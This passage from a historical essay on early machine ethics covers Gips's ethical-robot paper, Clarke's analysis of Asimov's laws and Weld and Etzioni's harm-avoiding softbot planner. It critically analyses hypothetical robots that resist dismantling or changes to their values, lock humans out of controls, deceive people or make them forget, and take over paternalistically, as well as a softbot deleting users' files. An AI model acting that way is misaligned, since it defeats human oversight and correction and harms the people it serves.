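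Gips matched virtue-based theories with connectionism. Carbonell had written the goals of POLITICS into the program as explicit symbols, whereas connectionists used artificial neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength. A network learns from examples by changing these strengths until its answers improve, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. Dietrich and Downes report that a focal point of the Florida workshop was the debate between connectionists, supporters of traditional AI and researchers who stressed a thinker's interaction with its surroundings.

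Gips thought that Aristotle's idea of acquiring virtue by practice fit well with connectionism, because both rely on training more than on abstract theory and emphasise perception and immediate response. He recommended the last chapter of Paul Churchland's *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), which treats moral knowledge in this way. For example, a designer might train a network on thousands of conversations between nurses and patients, each marked as kind or unkind, until it could classify new ones.

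Gips names no obstacle to this approach and gives it only a paragraph when he compares the three kinds of theory. But someone has to mark the conversations, and Aristotle's learners had teachers and lawmakers who were supposed to know already which acts were just. There is also no agreed list of virtues to teach. Gips reports that Plato had four cardinal virtues, Aquinas seven and Schopenhauer two.

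The result would also be hard to check, because a network trained in kindness would be as opaque to its designers as Wiener's checkers programs were to theirs. Gips observes that people today often turn the virtues into rules for action, asking someone to act justly rather than to be just. An engineer would be tempted to do the same, because a robot's actions are much easier to test than its character.

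Later writers also turned to virtue ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* lists a 2001 article by Kari Gwen Coleman on a virtue ethic for computational agents, and *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues that people trying to build moral machines should take inspiration from virtue ethics.

Gips had hoped that people would begin to develop a variety of systems, and they did, but this has not settled which theory to use. In their book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen found that working down from an ethical theory was computationally unworkable for real-time decisions, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on the book. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no consensus on which theory suits a given domain or which technique suits a given theory. Nallur also described objectively checking that a finished system works as an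 unsolved problem, which Gips's paper does not discuss.

### Robot saints and robot advisers

Utilitarianism makes demands at every moment of the day. Gips says a utilitarian must ask whether the money for a restaurant meal would do more good feeding starving children in Ethiopia, and must consider skipping the cinema and giving the price of the ticket to an organisation that inoculates babies. Critics have objected that nobody could live like this, and Gips quotes the philosopher Owen Flanagan's phrase about theories unsuitable "for creatures like us".

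Gips points out that a robot, unlike a person, could live as a moral saint without lapses, and that a government or a rich philanthropist could build thousands of ethical robots and release them to help people. He then questions, in brackets, whether we would like the consequences, and recalls the saying that the road to hell is paved with good intentions.

Gips does not pursue this doubt, although his own formula suggests how things might go wrong. Human benefactors have different ideas of what is good for people and argue about them, but a thousand copies of one robot would share the same weights and the same measure of well-being, so they would all make the same mistake at once. A robot also has no luxuries, such as restaurant dinners, to give up. Once it had spent all its own time on good works, it could do more good only by drawing on other people's time and money, and they might come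 to find it a nuisance or worse.

Gips comes closest to the fears of the singularitarians when he suggests that his saintly robots might do harm by following an ethical theory faithfully. He does not discuss machines that become more intelligent than people or improve their own design.

Gips also suggests that an ethical robot might "serve best as an advisor to humans", telling them which action would be best and why. This is more cautious than releasing saintly robots to act on their own, because a person can disregard a foolish recommendation before it does any harm. An advisor can also work more slowly, for example by taking an afternoon to give advice about a hospital's admissions policy.

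Requiring a robot to explain its verdicts would favour some designs over others. A robot that used Gert's rules could name the rule an action would break, and one that used the weighted sum could show its figures for each person. A trained network could give a verdict but no such reasons. If Gips wanted advisers above all, he had grounds for preferring Gert to Aristotle, but he doesn't make this argument.

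### Whether a programmed robot could be ethical

Gips distinguishes behaving ethically from being ethical, and compares the problem to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside might think he understands the language. Searle argued that he does not, and that a computer following the same rules would not either. Gips asks whether a robot that follows a program for good conduct might likewise fall short of being good.

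In the language case, our only evidence that other people have minds is their behaviour. Gips thinks the moral case also raises the old problem of free will. Perhaps a creature must make its own conscious choice to count as ethical. But he also asks whether human free will differs essentially from a robot's, and he doesn't answer. An illustration in the paper shows a robot before and after it becomes ethical, and Gips ends his discussion by asking whether the robot can earn its halo.

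Whether a robot that does the right things counts as ethical depends partly on the ethical theory. For a consequentialist, a robot acts rightly if it brings about the best available situation, whatever goes on inside it. Aristotle held that a just person chooses just acts for their own sake and from a settled character, so a robot that produces the right acts has not yet shown that it is just. The virtue approach may fit well with connectionism, as Gips thought, but it is a harder standard for a robot to meet.

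For many purposes, it hardly matters whether a robot deserves moral credit for acting ethically. An old man lying on the kitchen floor needs an ambulance whether or not the robot chose freely to call it. Credit matters more when something goes wrong and people want to know whether to blame the robot or the person who programmed it. Gips does not discuss this question of blame.

### First steps in "a new field"

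Gips wanted ethical robots partly because they could usefully act in the world and give advice. He also hoped that building them would help people understand ethics better, and perhaps behave better. He supported this hope by quoting the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that a person does not really understand something until he can teach it to a computer as an algorithm.

Waldrop had made much the same point when he compared the computer to a Martian. Gips complained more specifically that ethical systems which seem well worked out often prove too vague to program. Gert's test for exceptions, which Gips discusses in his paper, is an example. It is easy enough to follow when reading, and the difficulties appear only when one asks what the robot should do first.

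The educational benefit would be smaller for a trained network. Knuth was writing about algorithms that someone has to spell out, and networks are appealing because they don't require this. A designer could train a robot to behave kindly without learning anything about kindness.

Gips wondered whether philosophers were the right people to ask. In the 1980s, programmers known as knowledge engineers had built "expert systems" by asking specialists how they made decisions and turning the answers into rules. He suggested that perhaps a knowledge engineer should follow Mother Teresa around, ask her why she acted as she did, and put her reasoning into a program. This might supply some of the detail that ethical theories lack. But many of her reasons were religious ones that other people would not accept, and choosing her as the expert is already a moral judgement.

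Gips called this work a robotic or AI approach to ethics and compared it with the approaches of philosophers, who look for general principles, and those of psychologists and sociologists, who study how people live. He also distinguished it from the "more 'traditional' topic" of the ethics of building and using computers. This is the distinction between machine ethics and computer ethics, though he used neither term.

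Gips described two other papers at the workshop as important first steps in this new field. One was "A Conscience for Pinocchio: A Computational Model of Ethical Cognition", by Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford. Gips said it described the first actual computer system of this kind he had heard of, and that they had based it on work in psychological ethics. Adams-Webber had collaborated in the 1980s with Vladimir Lefebvre, who published an algebraic model of ethical cognition in 1980, and the similar subtitle suggests that the system drew partly on his work. If so, it started from how people make moral judgements rather than from theories of how they should make them, as Gips did.

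Gips said only that A. F. Umar Khan's "The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems" presented a variety of interesting ideas about designing and implementing ethical systems. The subject is important because a machine that continues to learn after its designers have finished with it may not keep the behaviour they tested. *Android epistemology* includes Khan's paper, directly after Gips's, but not the one by Adams-Webber and Ford.

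Mediamatic's reviewer called two of the book's chapters "slightly substandard", one on whether machines are capable of moral consciousness and the other on whether they are capable of aesthetic judgement. He did not name them, but the one on moral consciousness was presumably either Gips's or Khan's.

Three papers on ethical machines at a meeting of 40 people suggest that the idea was circulating by 1991, at least among researchers interested in both AI and philosophy. Gips still thought the field was new. He cited Asimov for the Three Laws and Ross and Gert for the ethics, but not Wiener, Good, LaChat or Waldrop.

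## Clarke's analysis of Asimov's laws, 1993 and 1994

Gips discussed Asimov's laws only briefly before he turned to the philosophers. Two years after the Florida workshop, Roger Clarke examined the laws much more closely, and he was more concerned with whether they would work than with whether they were fair to robots. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) appeared in two parts, in December 1993 and January 1994, in IEEE Computer, a magazine for computing professionals. Clarke worked on information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, in the Department of Commerce at the Australian National University.

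Clarke opened with a tribute to Asimov, who had died in April 1992. He treated the stories as a thought experiment instead of as literature. Asimov had proposed a design for controlling machines that act partly on their own, and over the next 45 years he imagined what would happen if someone built it. Clarke wanted to find out whether such control was possible in the real world. He grouped the stories by the kind of trouble in them, regardless of date.

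Clarke thought the laws had become so familiar that they influenced roboticists and software developers, if only subconsciously. Readers kept telling the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer that the laws guided modern AI research, and Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, replied: "Nope, they're not." Both could be right, since an engineer may go into robotics because of Asimov without trying to implement his laws. The rescue roboticist Robin Murphy later wrote, in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), that people were taking the laws seriously as a framework for discussing how humans and robots interact.

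Clarke also had a more practical reason for writing. Computers already ran chemical processes, air conditioning and automated warehouses, and the staff who worked with these systems often had little power to question a decision. He considered many of the systems "arguably robotic in nature already", although none looked human.

### Where the laws go wrong

Clarke wrote that any set of "machine values" leaves enormous scope for ambiguity. In "Risk", someone tells a robot to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and wrecks the mechanism. The words "harm" and "human" matter more, because people's safety depends on them. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot notices that unwelcome truths hurt people, counts this as harm, and tells them whatever they want to hear. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* dates that story to May 1941, ten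 months before all three laws appeared in print, so Asimov was already writing about problems with the First Law when he introduced it.

A designer could also define a human being by skin colour, height or accent. The robots in the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire* realise that the laws would then protect only the people their designers chose. A robot with such a definition could attack everyone else without breaking any of the laws.

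A robot would need judgement even if the laws' terms were clearly defined. In "Robbie", the first of the robot stories, a robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. A robot that refused to risk hurting her at all would have let the tractor hit her. The First Law gives no way to compare a likely bruise with an unlikely death, or one life with several. Clarke imagines a man who threatens to kill himself unless the robot injures somebody else. In some of the later stories, robots count lives because judging each person's worth would take too long. Clarke adds that the probabilities a robot uses are only estimates.

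Asimov's repairs made the laws more complex. In *The Robots of Dawn*, robots on some planets have a stronger law of self-preservation. Harm done by acting generally counts for more than harm done by failing to act, and a robot must prefer truth to falsehood if the harm is about equal. Robots also vary the speed of their response. Each refinement is sensible, but a person would need training in logic and a great deal of concentration to predict the result. Clarke remarks that he might find it easier to defer to the robot, even though the laws were meant to keep humans in charge.

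It is also hard to tell whether a robot has the right laws. In "Little Lost Robot", people work for short periods in gamma radiation that does them little harm, and the robots keep rescuing them. Officials therefore obtain robots that may not injure a human but need not prevent harm. One of these robots could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, nothing would oblige the robot to catch it. Clarke took this as a warning that removing half of a rule can undermine the other half, and that engineers need ways to detect such changes, whether accidental or deliberate. He thought military systems could not be tested effectively, because no test can reproduce everything an enemy might do.

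People may also hand over control and be unable to get it back. The robot in "Reason" keeps the engineers out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam more steadily than they can. Clarke reads the First Law as requiring this, since someone might get hurt if people ran the beam less well. Ordering the robot to open the door would not help, because preventing harm outranks obedience.

### The robot that ran in circles

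Clarke's main example of deadlock is the story that introduced the three laws together. In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back, and Donovan's tracking shows it going round and round the pool. Powell works out why:

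1. Donovan gave the order casually, so Speedy's drive to obey it is weak.
2. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself.
3. Carbon monoxide is leaking from the ground near the pool. It corrodes iron, which Speedy is mostly made of, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer.
4. Far from the pool the drive to obey is stronger, and Speedy advances. Near the pool the drive to protect itself is stronger, and it retreats.
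5. At some distance in between, the two drives are equal. The points at that distance form a circle, and Speedy stays on it.

The story gives no figures for the drives, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 10 at any distance, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 16 at the pool, falling by 1 for every hundred yards away. Speedy advances at 1,200 yards, where the push is 4, and retreats at 200 yards, where the push is 14. The pull and the push balance at 600 yards.

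Donovan suggests increasing the danger, so the engineers throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy. The acid gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. If this adds 3 to the push, the balance moves out to 900 yards, then back to 600 when the gas drifts away. In the story, Speedy similarly backs off, then returns to its circle once the gas disperses. Powell then walks out into the sun, where he will die unless Speedy helps him. The First Law overwhelms both other drives, and Speedy carries him to safety. The engineers then send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

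Clarke likens the case to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves midway between two equal piles of hay. He suggests that a robot that detects a deadlock could choose a plan at random, or make a small arbitrary change, such as moving a short distance, and then reconsider. A small move would save the donkey by bringing it closer to one pile, but it would not free Speedy. At 500 yards the push is 11 against a pull of 10, so Speedy would go back to 600 yards, as it did after the acid. Speedy would have to pick a plan and stick to it, as the robots in *The Robots of Dawn* do when two choices seem equally bad.

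The deadlock also depends on a mechanism that the wording of the laws doesn't mention: Speedy's brain gives each law a strength and lets the strengths compete. As the laws are worded, orders outrank self-preservation, so Speedy should have walked into the gas however casually Donovan spoke. A strict ranking would have prevented the deadlock, but then one careless remark could have destroyed a very expensive robot and the engineers' best hope of survival. Speedy's makers therefore had a good reason to use strengths. Anyone adapting Carbonell's goal trees would face the same choice between ranks and weights.

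Strictly ranking the laws would not settle conflicts within a single law. Two people may be in equal danger when the robot can reach only one of them, or two people may give it contradictory orders. Clarke also discusses a robot in "Robot Dreams" that must not move, speak or hear until someone says its name. He asks how it could notice its name without listening, and whether a burglar could disable a robot guard with such an order. The duty to prevent harm would in principle override the burglar's order, but a robot that has stopped listening may never learn that anyone is in danger.

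### Values that are hard to change

The manufacturer in Asimov's stories leases its robots instead of selling them, and can withdraw each one after at most 25 years, so faulty old models do not stay in use forever. Clarke expected real engineers to have more trouble with old models. He thought, based on experience with software, that changing an existing program to do something new is at least ten times as hard as writing a new one. The alternative is to destroy the old robots, and he thought they would resist because the Third Law requires them to protect themselves.

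This argument is weak as he states it. Orders override the Third Law, and Clarke himself observes that a robot apparently has to submit to dismantling if a human tells it to. Resistance is more likely under the modified laws of *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot would question an order to destroy itself. The First Law could also lead a robot to resist. If a nursing robot believed that its patients would suffer without it, its duty to prevent harm would outrank any order to leave.

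Clarke's larger worry was that people's values change. The laws protect only humans, not animals, plants or intelligent beings from other planets. A future culture might care much more about these, or might greatly value inanimate things. If engineers had meanwhile built late-twentieth-century values into robots, that culture might have trouble "wresting the right to change the values" of the machines it had inherited. He concluded that if machines are to have values, people must be able to change those values.

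Clarke thought the main obstacle was that most of these values would be implicit. Their effects would be spread throughout a system, so an engineer could not remove them by replacing a single module. For example, the programmers of a system that allocates public housing may assume that a household is a married couple with children. The assumption affects the questions on the application form, the formula for awarding points, the sizes of flat that the program can match to an applicant, and the monthly reports. A later government could quickly change the formula, but unmarried couples would still have nowhere on the form to enter a partner, even though nobody had written a rule against them.

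The interchangeable ideologies in POLITICS show that a small system can have explicit, replaceable values if its author plans for them. Clarke was writing about large systems that many people had modified over many years, in which values would be harder to replace. Replacing them would be harder still in the neural networks in Gips's paper, which have no written rules.

The laws could add to the difficulty. Suppose a society comes to accept that doctors may help a dying patient end his life. A robot that still counts this as harm would have to prevent it. The robot might also have to stop engineers from changing its definition of harm, since by its existing definition the change would let people come to harm. Clarke does not take the argument this far, but he repeats the general problem in the abstract of his second part, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1994).

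### The Zeroth Law

In *Robots and Empire*, Asimov added a Zeroth Law, under which a robot may not injure humanity or, by failing to act, let humanity come to harm. The original three laws apply only where they do not conflict with it. The Zeroth Law was meant to fix a fault in the First Law, which requires a robot to protect the person in front of it even if he is about to release a virus that will kill everyone else.

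A roboticist in the novel objects that one can point to an injured person but not to injured humanity. The robot replies that it might detect the hum of every human mind at once, but this answer depends on telepathy and so doesn't help engineers. Clarke agreed that the new law made judgement much harder, because an action's effects on a whole species are far more difficult to estimate than its effects on one person. Asimov seems to have thought so too. In the novel, the first robot to act on the law breaks down because it cannot be sure it has done the right thing.

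Clarke's main objection to the zeroth law was that it leads to robot paternalism. Somebody has to decide what is good for humanity, and the robots judge themselves the most capable of doing so. Since the law outranks both obedience and the safety of individuals, robots may disobey, deceive or even injure people whenever they believe humanity will benefit. For example, one of Asimov's robots can read and influence minds. People would be alarmed to find this out, and alarm is a kind of harm, so the laws permit the robot to make them forget it.

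In the later novels, the robots decide that choosing between humans is not enough and that "we must be able to shape" them. People with no challenges left become placid and stagnant. The robots may come to count themselves as "human", and finally to apply the word only to themselves. Clarke points out that this would be a takeover without force. He claims only that an attractive addition to the laws could have very large consequences, not that this outcome is inevitable.

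Some of this paternalism was already in the First Law, which makes no exception for risks that people choose to run. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* discusses robots that care for elderly people. Asimov's laws suit such a robot if its main job is to keep its owner safe, but not if its job is to help her go on living as she chooses. Under the First Law, it might stop her from using the stairs. The Zeroth Law extends this paternalism to the whole species, and also lets a robot hurt one person for the sake of the rest.

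### Seven laws instead of three

Clarke thought the published laws did not fully explain what Asimov's robots do. He looked for further rules implicit in the stories and arranged them with the published ones in an extended set.

| Law | What it requires | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | A robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the laws | The other laws cannot stop a robot in which they have failed |
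| Law Zero | Do not injure humanity or let it come to harm | The 1940s laws protect only individuals |
| Law One | Do not injure a human or let one come to harm | Asimov's original wording made no exception for a higher law |
| Law Two | Obey humans, and after them robots of higher rank | A human would have to order each robot to obey its robot overseer |
| Law Three | Protect robots of higher rank, and after them yourself | A group of robots might not protect the overseer it depends on |
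| Law Four | Perform the duties in your program | Someone would have to keep giving orders for routine work |
| Procreation Law | Take no part in designing or making a robot unless its actions will be subject to the laws | Robots could build other robots that lack the laws |

Laws One to Four each give way to any law above them. The Meta-Law comes from a remark in "Robbie" that a robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law. This requires some part of the robot to monitor the rest for possible breaches and shut it down in time. Clarke suspected that this would strain the available technology and perhaps logic. It also raises the question of what would monitor that part. He concluded that robots would always depend on outside people or machines to design and maintain them.

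The provisions about rank were also more complicated than they looked, because overseers may have overseers of their own. The robots therefore need a chain of command, but Clarke did not want any one robot or person to have the last word. He pointed to the checks and balances of democratic government, in which another body can review or overrule even the most senior one. His extended set of laws includes nothing of this kind.

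The laws have other gaps. Law Four ranks below self-preservation, so a robot built to inspect damaged reactors would stay outside until a human ordered it in. Clarke calls for a ban on any act that could leave any robot outside the laws, but the Procreation Law covers only design and manufacture, so a robot could reprogram an existing robot without violating that law. No law for robots can stop a human manufacturer from leaving the laws out, so Clarke says human law would have to forbid this.

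A robot can also cause harm that it does not foresee. In *The Naked Sun*, a human could poison someone by telling one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and neither robot would know what it had done. A character complains that the First Law should include the words "to its knowledge". Clarke reports the complaint but does not add the words to his own Law One, which they would make more accurate but no safer.

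Clarke did not think the extended set of laws would always produce good behaviour. He drew it up partly to show how quickly three short laws turn into a complicated code. Real laws for robots would have to rest on ethics as well as engineering, so people would have to agree on them politically. He expected the result to be a document full of "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

### What Clarke asked of the profession

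Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, showed that it was "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules, although Asimov had set out to show the opposite.

Clarke suggested that the people who build the machines could use the content of Asimov's laws as guidelines for their own work, from the first design to maintenance. For example, the laws protect all humans equally, whereas organisations usually design a computer system for their own benefit. He wanted professional bodies to consider everyone a system affects, and thought governments might require public discussion before a large project went ahead, as they did for major construction projects.

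He also wanted technologists to be careful about which decisions they automated. A machine can make a decision when people know the right method and the data it needs. Other decisions, such as finding an unknown fault, should stay with humans, who can recognise when the usual method does not apply. He noted that decisions can move between these groups. For example, a reliable diagnostic program could become dangerous if a family of viruses mutated quickly enough. Even a sound program should not present its results with more authority than they deserve, and its users should have to keep using their own expertise.

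Machines would still do harm, so Clarke asked legislators to settle in advance who would be liable. Liability is fairly easy to assign in most of Asimov's stories because the manufacturer still owns the robot, but in real jurisdictions Clarke found gaps, high costs and long delays. He also asked professional associations to revise their codes of ethics, which generally did not cover machines that act on the world.

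Nearly all of this is computer ethics. Clarke began with the rules a machine might follow, concluded that they could not reliably control it, and ended with the duties of its makers. Gips had read the same laws and wanted to replace them with a better ethical theory.

### From fiction to engineering

Asimov needed the laws to go wrong, because stories in which robots completed their tasks without trouble would not have sold. He said the laws contained just enough ambiguity for new stories. Engineers therefore cannot use the number of failures in his fiction to estimate how often real robots would fail. One well-constructed story can still show that a particular rule has a gap, just as a single counterexample can refute a conjecture. To show that every set of rules has gaps, Clarke needed reasons that do not depend on Asimov's wording or plots.

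Several of Clarke's objections do not depend on Asimov's fictional positronic brains. Whatever the rule, someone must decide whether its terms fit the case at hand. Any rule about outcomes requires predictions, which may be wrong. Owners need to check that a machine follows its rules, and may later want different ones. Murphy and Woods drew similar lessons in *Beyond Asimov* (2009), writing that Asimov's stories illustrate the "omnipresence of trade-offs" and the impossibility of assuring timely, correct actions in every situation.

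Other objections apply only to some designs. A robot would circle a pool forever only if it balanced competing drives as Speedy does. The Third Law can make a robot fight for its own survival only if someone gives the robot that law. The robot in "Reason" can lock people out because Asimov ranked preventing harm above obedience. A designer could reverse that order, but the robot would then obey a murderer. The takeover in the later novels requires robots that can reinterpret their own laws and, for much of the plot, read minds.

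Any two duties can conflict, but the conflict need not cause deadlock. An industrial robot can stop whenever it has no permitted action, because stopping is usually safe in a factory, but an aircraft's autopilot does not have that option.

Clarke's conclusion is also too broad as he words it. The rule that a lift cannot move while its doors are open is very reliable, because a switch can detect whether they are open. No switch can detect whether someone has come to harm, so his argument is strong against rules that use words like "harm" in an unrestricted world, but much weaker against narrow rules about things a machine can detect. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed a technical version of the First Law for software that was closer to these narrow rules.

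The university's record of the second part of Clarke's article lists 78 citations. Cambridge University Press reprinted the article as a chapter, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (2011), in the anthology that also includes Gips's paper. The next chapter argues that the Three Laws are an unacceptable basis for machine ethics.

Most of the 50 entries in Clarke's two reference lists are works by Asimov. The others are mainly science fiction and books about robots and computing, including Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He does not cite Wiener, Good, LaChat, Waldrop, Gips or Vinge. He discusses robots that design and build other robots, and warns that this will make human control more important. His source for the idea is Asimov's 1950s novel *The Naked Sun*.

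## Weld and Etzioni's software agents that avoid harm, 1994

Clarke doubted that rules could reliably control a robot. In 1994, the year the second part of his article appeared, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to state part of the First Law precisely enough for a program to check. They published *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), subtitled "a call to arms", at that year's AAAI conference.

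Weld and Etzioni worked on softbots, programs that carry out a user's goals by issuing commands to a computer or network. A user might want to find a message in old mail files or print a document, and the softbot would work out the necessary commands. Etzioni and two colleagues had written a report the year before on building softbots for the UNIX operating system. Weld and Etzioni admitted that "The First Law of Agenthood" might have been a better title, but kept "Robotics" as a tribute to Asimov.

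Weld and Etzioni's motive was practical. People were beginning to deploy agents where they could do real damage, and Weld and Etzioni thought society would reject such agents without "some credible means of making them safe". They do not mention machines more intelligent than people. They cite mostly technical work on planning, along with Asimov's "Runaround" and a survey of software safety by Nancy Leveson. They do not cite Wiener, Good, LaChat, Waldrop, Gips, Clarke or Vinge.

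### An order with a harmful solution

In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot succeeds, but the user then discovers that it has deleted irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. In the other, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

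Both agents did what they were told. The user could have added "without deleting my papers" to the order, but the softbot might then have deleted his mail. He would also have to repeat every exception in his next order, even if it had nothing to do with disk space. Weld and Etzioni made a similar objection to agents that react to events without planning. An engineer would have to make such an agent safe for each goal separately, and start again for each user with a different idea of harm.

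Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores states of the world as Gips's evaluation function does. The agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case would mean examining every plan. They considered making the agent prove each action harmless before taking it, but this, too, needed more computation than they thought practical. They chose constraints that a user could state once and that would apply to every later order.

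### How a planner works

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. It represents a situation, or state, as a set of facts, such as "letter.txt is compressed", and a goal as a set of facts that should be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

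*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard form. If *s* is the set of facts that are true now, and *s* includes all the preconditions of action *a*, then taking the action produces the state

(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

That is, the planner removes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and leaves everything else alone.

Suppose the goal is to print letter.txt, which is compressed. Weld and Etzioni's kind of planner works backwards from the goal. The print command would achieve it, but needs an uncompressed file. Getting an uncompressed file becomes a subgoal, which the uncompress command achieves. Nothing else is missing, so the plan is to uncompress the file and then print it. If the planner reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries a different action.

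Weld and Etzioni adopted the assumptions of classical planning, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines as planning for a world that is fully observable, deterministic and static. In such a world, the agent knows every relevant fact, each action has one predictable result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In their model, actions could also have conditional effects, which happen only in certain circumstances.

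### Conditions the agent must not disturb

The first of their two constraints, dont-disturb, names a condition that the agent must not make false. The one that protects the user's documents is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for any file. The agent must make sure that each file now on the disk either stays there or has a copy on tape. It may therefore delete a file only if a copy is on tape.

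The formal definition covers a plan with actions A₁ to Aₙ. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after action *j*. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

A substitution replaces variables with particular names, for example *f* with paper.tex, and ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. Anything that satisfied the condition at the start must still satisfy it after every action.

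Under this definition, the agent does not have to correct existing faults. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a constraint protects the privacy of all of Gore's files, but one of them is already readable by other people. The agent must not expose any more of the files, but it need not hide that one. This also ensures that dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. For ordinary rules about what must be true, no general procedure can determine whether a set of rules is consistent.

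Weld and Etzioni made a mistake in illustrating this point. They wrote that a constraint on the contradiction "P and not P" is legal and forbids any change to P. By their own definition, it forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. They needed two constraints, one protecting P and the other protecting "not P". A user could easily make the same mistake by writing a single constraint that each file be both private and backed up. A private file without a backup fails that condition from the start, so the softbot would be allowed to publish it under their definition.

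### Checking each action as the planner adds it

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. A function called *violation* calculates when the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the violation occurs when Q is false. The function may also determine that the effect always breaks the constraint or never does.

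Unless the answer is "never", the planner has four possible responses:

1. It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then does no new damage.
2. It can confront a conditional effect by making sure that the circumstances that trigger it do not arise. For example, if a copying program deletes the original only when a certain setting is on, the planner can have the agent turn the setting off first.
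3. It can evade the violation by making some other part of the constraint true. The planner works out what must be true before the action so that the constraint will still hold afterwards, and adopts that as a subgoal.
4. It can refuse to add the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Weld and Etzioni applied this to the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a document. The following figures are invented to complete their example. The disk holds 100 megabytes and 92 are in use, so the softbot must free more than two to bring usage below 90. Deleting paper.tex would be enough, since it takes up three megabytes, but the file has no copy on tape.

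The planner calculates that deleting paper.tex would violate the constraint if the file is not on tape. It cannot disavow this effect, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It can still evade the violation if paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. Deleting a file from the disk does not change the tape, so the copy must be there beforehand. The planner finds an archive command that makes this copy and requires only that the file exists and a tape is in the drive. The command doesn't threaten the constraint, so the planner puts it before the deletion.

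| Moment | On disk? | On tape? | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | Holds |
| After archiving | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| After archiving and deleting | No | Yes | Holds |
| After deleting without archiving | No | No | Broken |

If the drive is empty and the softbot cannot load a tape, the planner must reject the deletion and consider other files. If no safe deletion frees enough space, the softbot must refuse the user's order, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over orders.

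Checking an action against a constraint is fast, taking time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The total search time is harder to predict. Refusing actions may speed up the planner by leaving fewer possibilities to examine, but a safe plan may be much longer than an unsafe one, and the planner might never finish.

The guarantee covers only the condition as written. The softbot could free space by emptying paper.tex, which would satisfy the constraint because a file of that name would remain on the disk. It could also delete the file when the tape held only last month's draft. The terms "file" and "written to tape" are still ambiguous, as Clarke found "harm" to be, but a programmer can fix the ambiguity once someone notices it.

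### Tidying up afterwards

A dont-disturb constraint is sometimes too strict. A user who keeps old mail compressed doesn't mind if the softbot uncompresses it to search for a message, provided that it compresses the mail again. Weld and Etzioni's second constraint, restore, covers such cases. A plan with goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

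Wₙ describes the world after the last action, and ¬ means "not". The condition may be false while the agent is working, but it must be true again at the end unless the goal requires otherwise. For example, if the user orders the softbot to uncompress a file, it leaves the file uncompressed when it finishes.

The planner first finds a safe way to carry out the order, without considering tidiness. It then checks the plan for effects that violate a restore constraint and adds a clean-up goal for each mess. In the printing example, the final plan is to uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. Cleaning up can make a new mess, so the planner checks the added actions too. For example, a robot that wipes a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner has it sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

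If the planner can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and goes on to the next, so it may leave a mess it could have avoided. Suppose two actions would achieve the user's goal safely, but one would permanently stain the carpet. The planner might choose that one before it considers tidiness, and it does not go back to change its choice. Weld and Etzioni reported that this had not happened in the cases they investigated, which they attributed partly to most actions on a computer or in a kitchen being reversible. But they did not offer a systematic trial.

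Together, the constraints rank dont-disturb strictly above the user's orders, and the user's orders strictly above restore. The drawback, common to strict rankings, is that the softbot would refuse an urgent order if obeying it meant deleting an old shopping list that had no copy on tape.

### What the design leaves open

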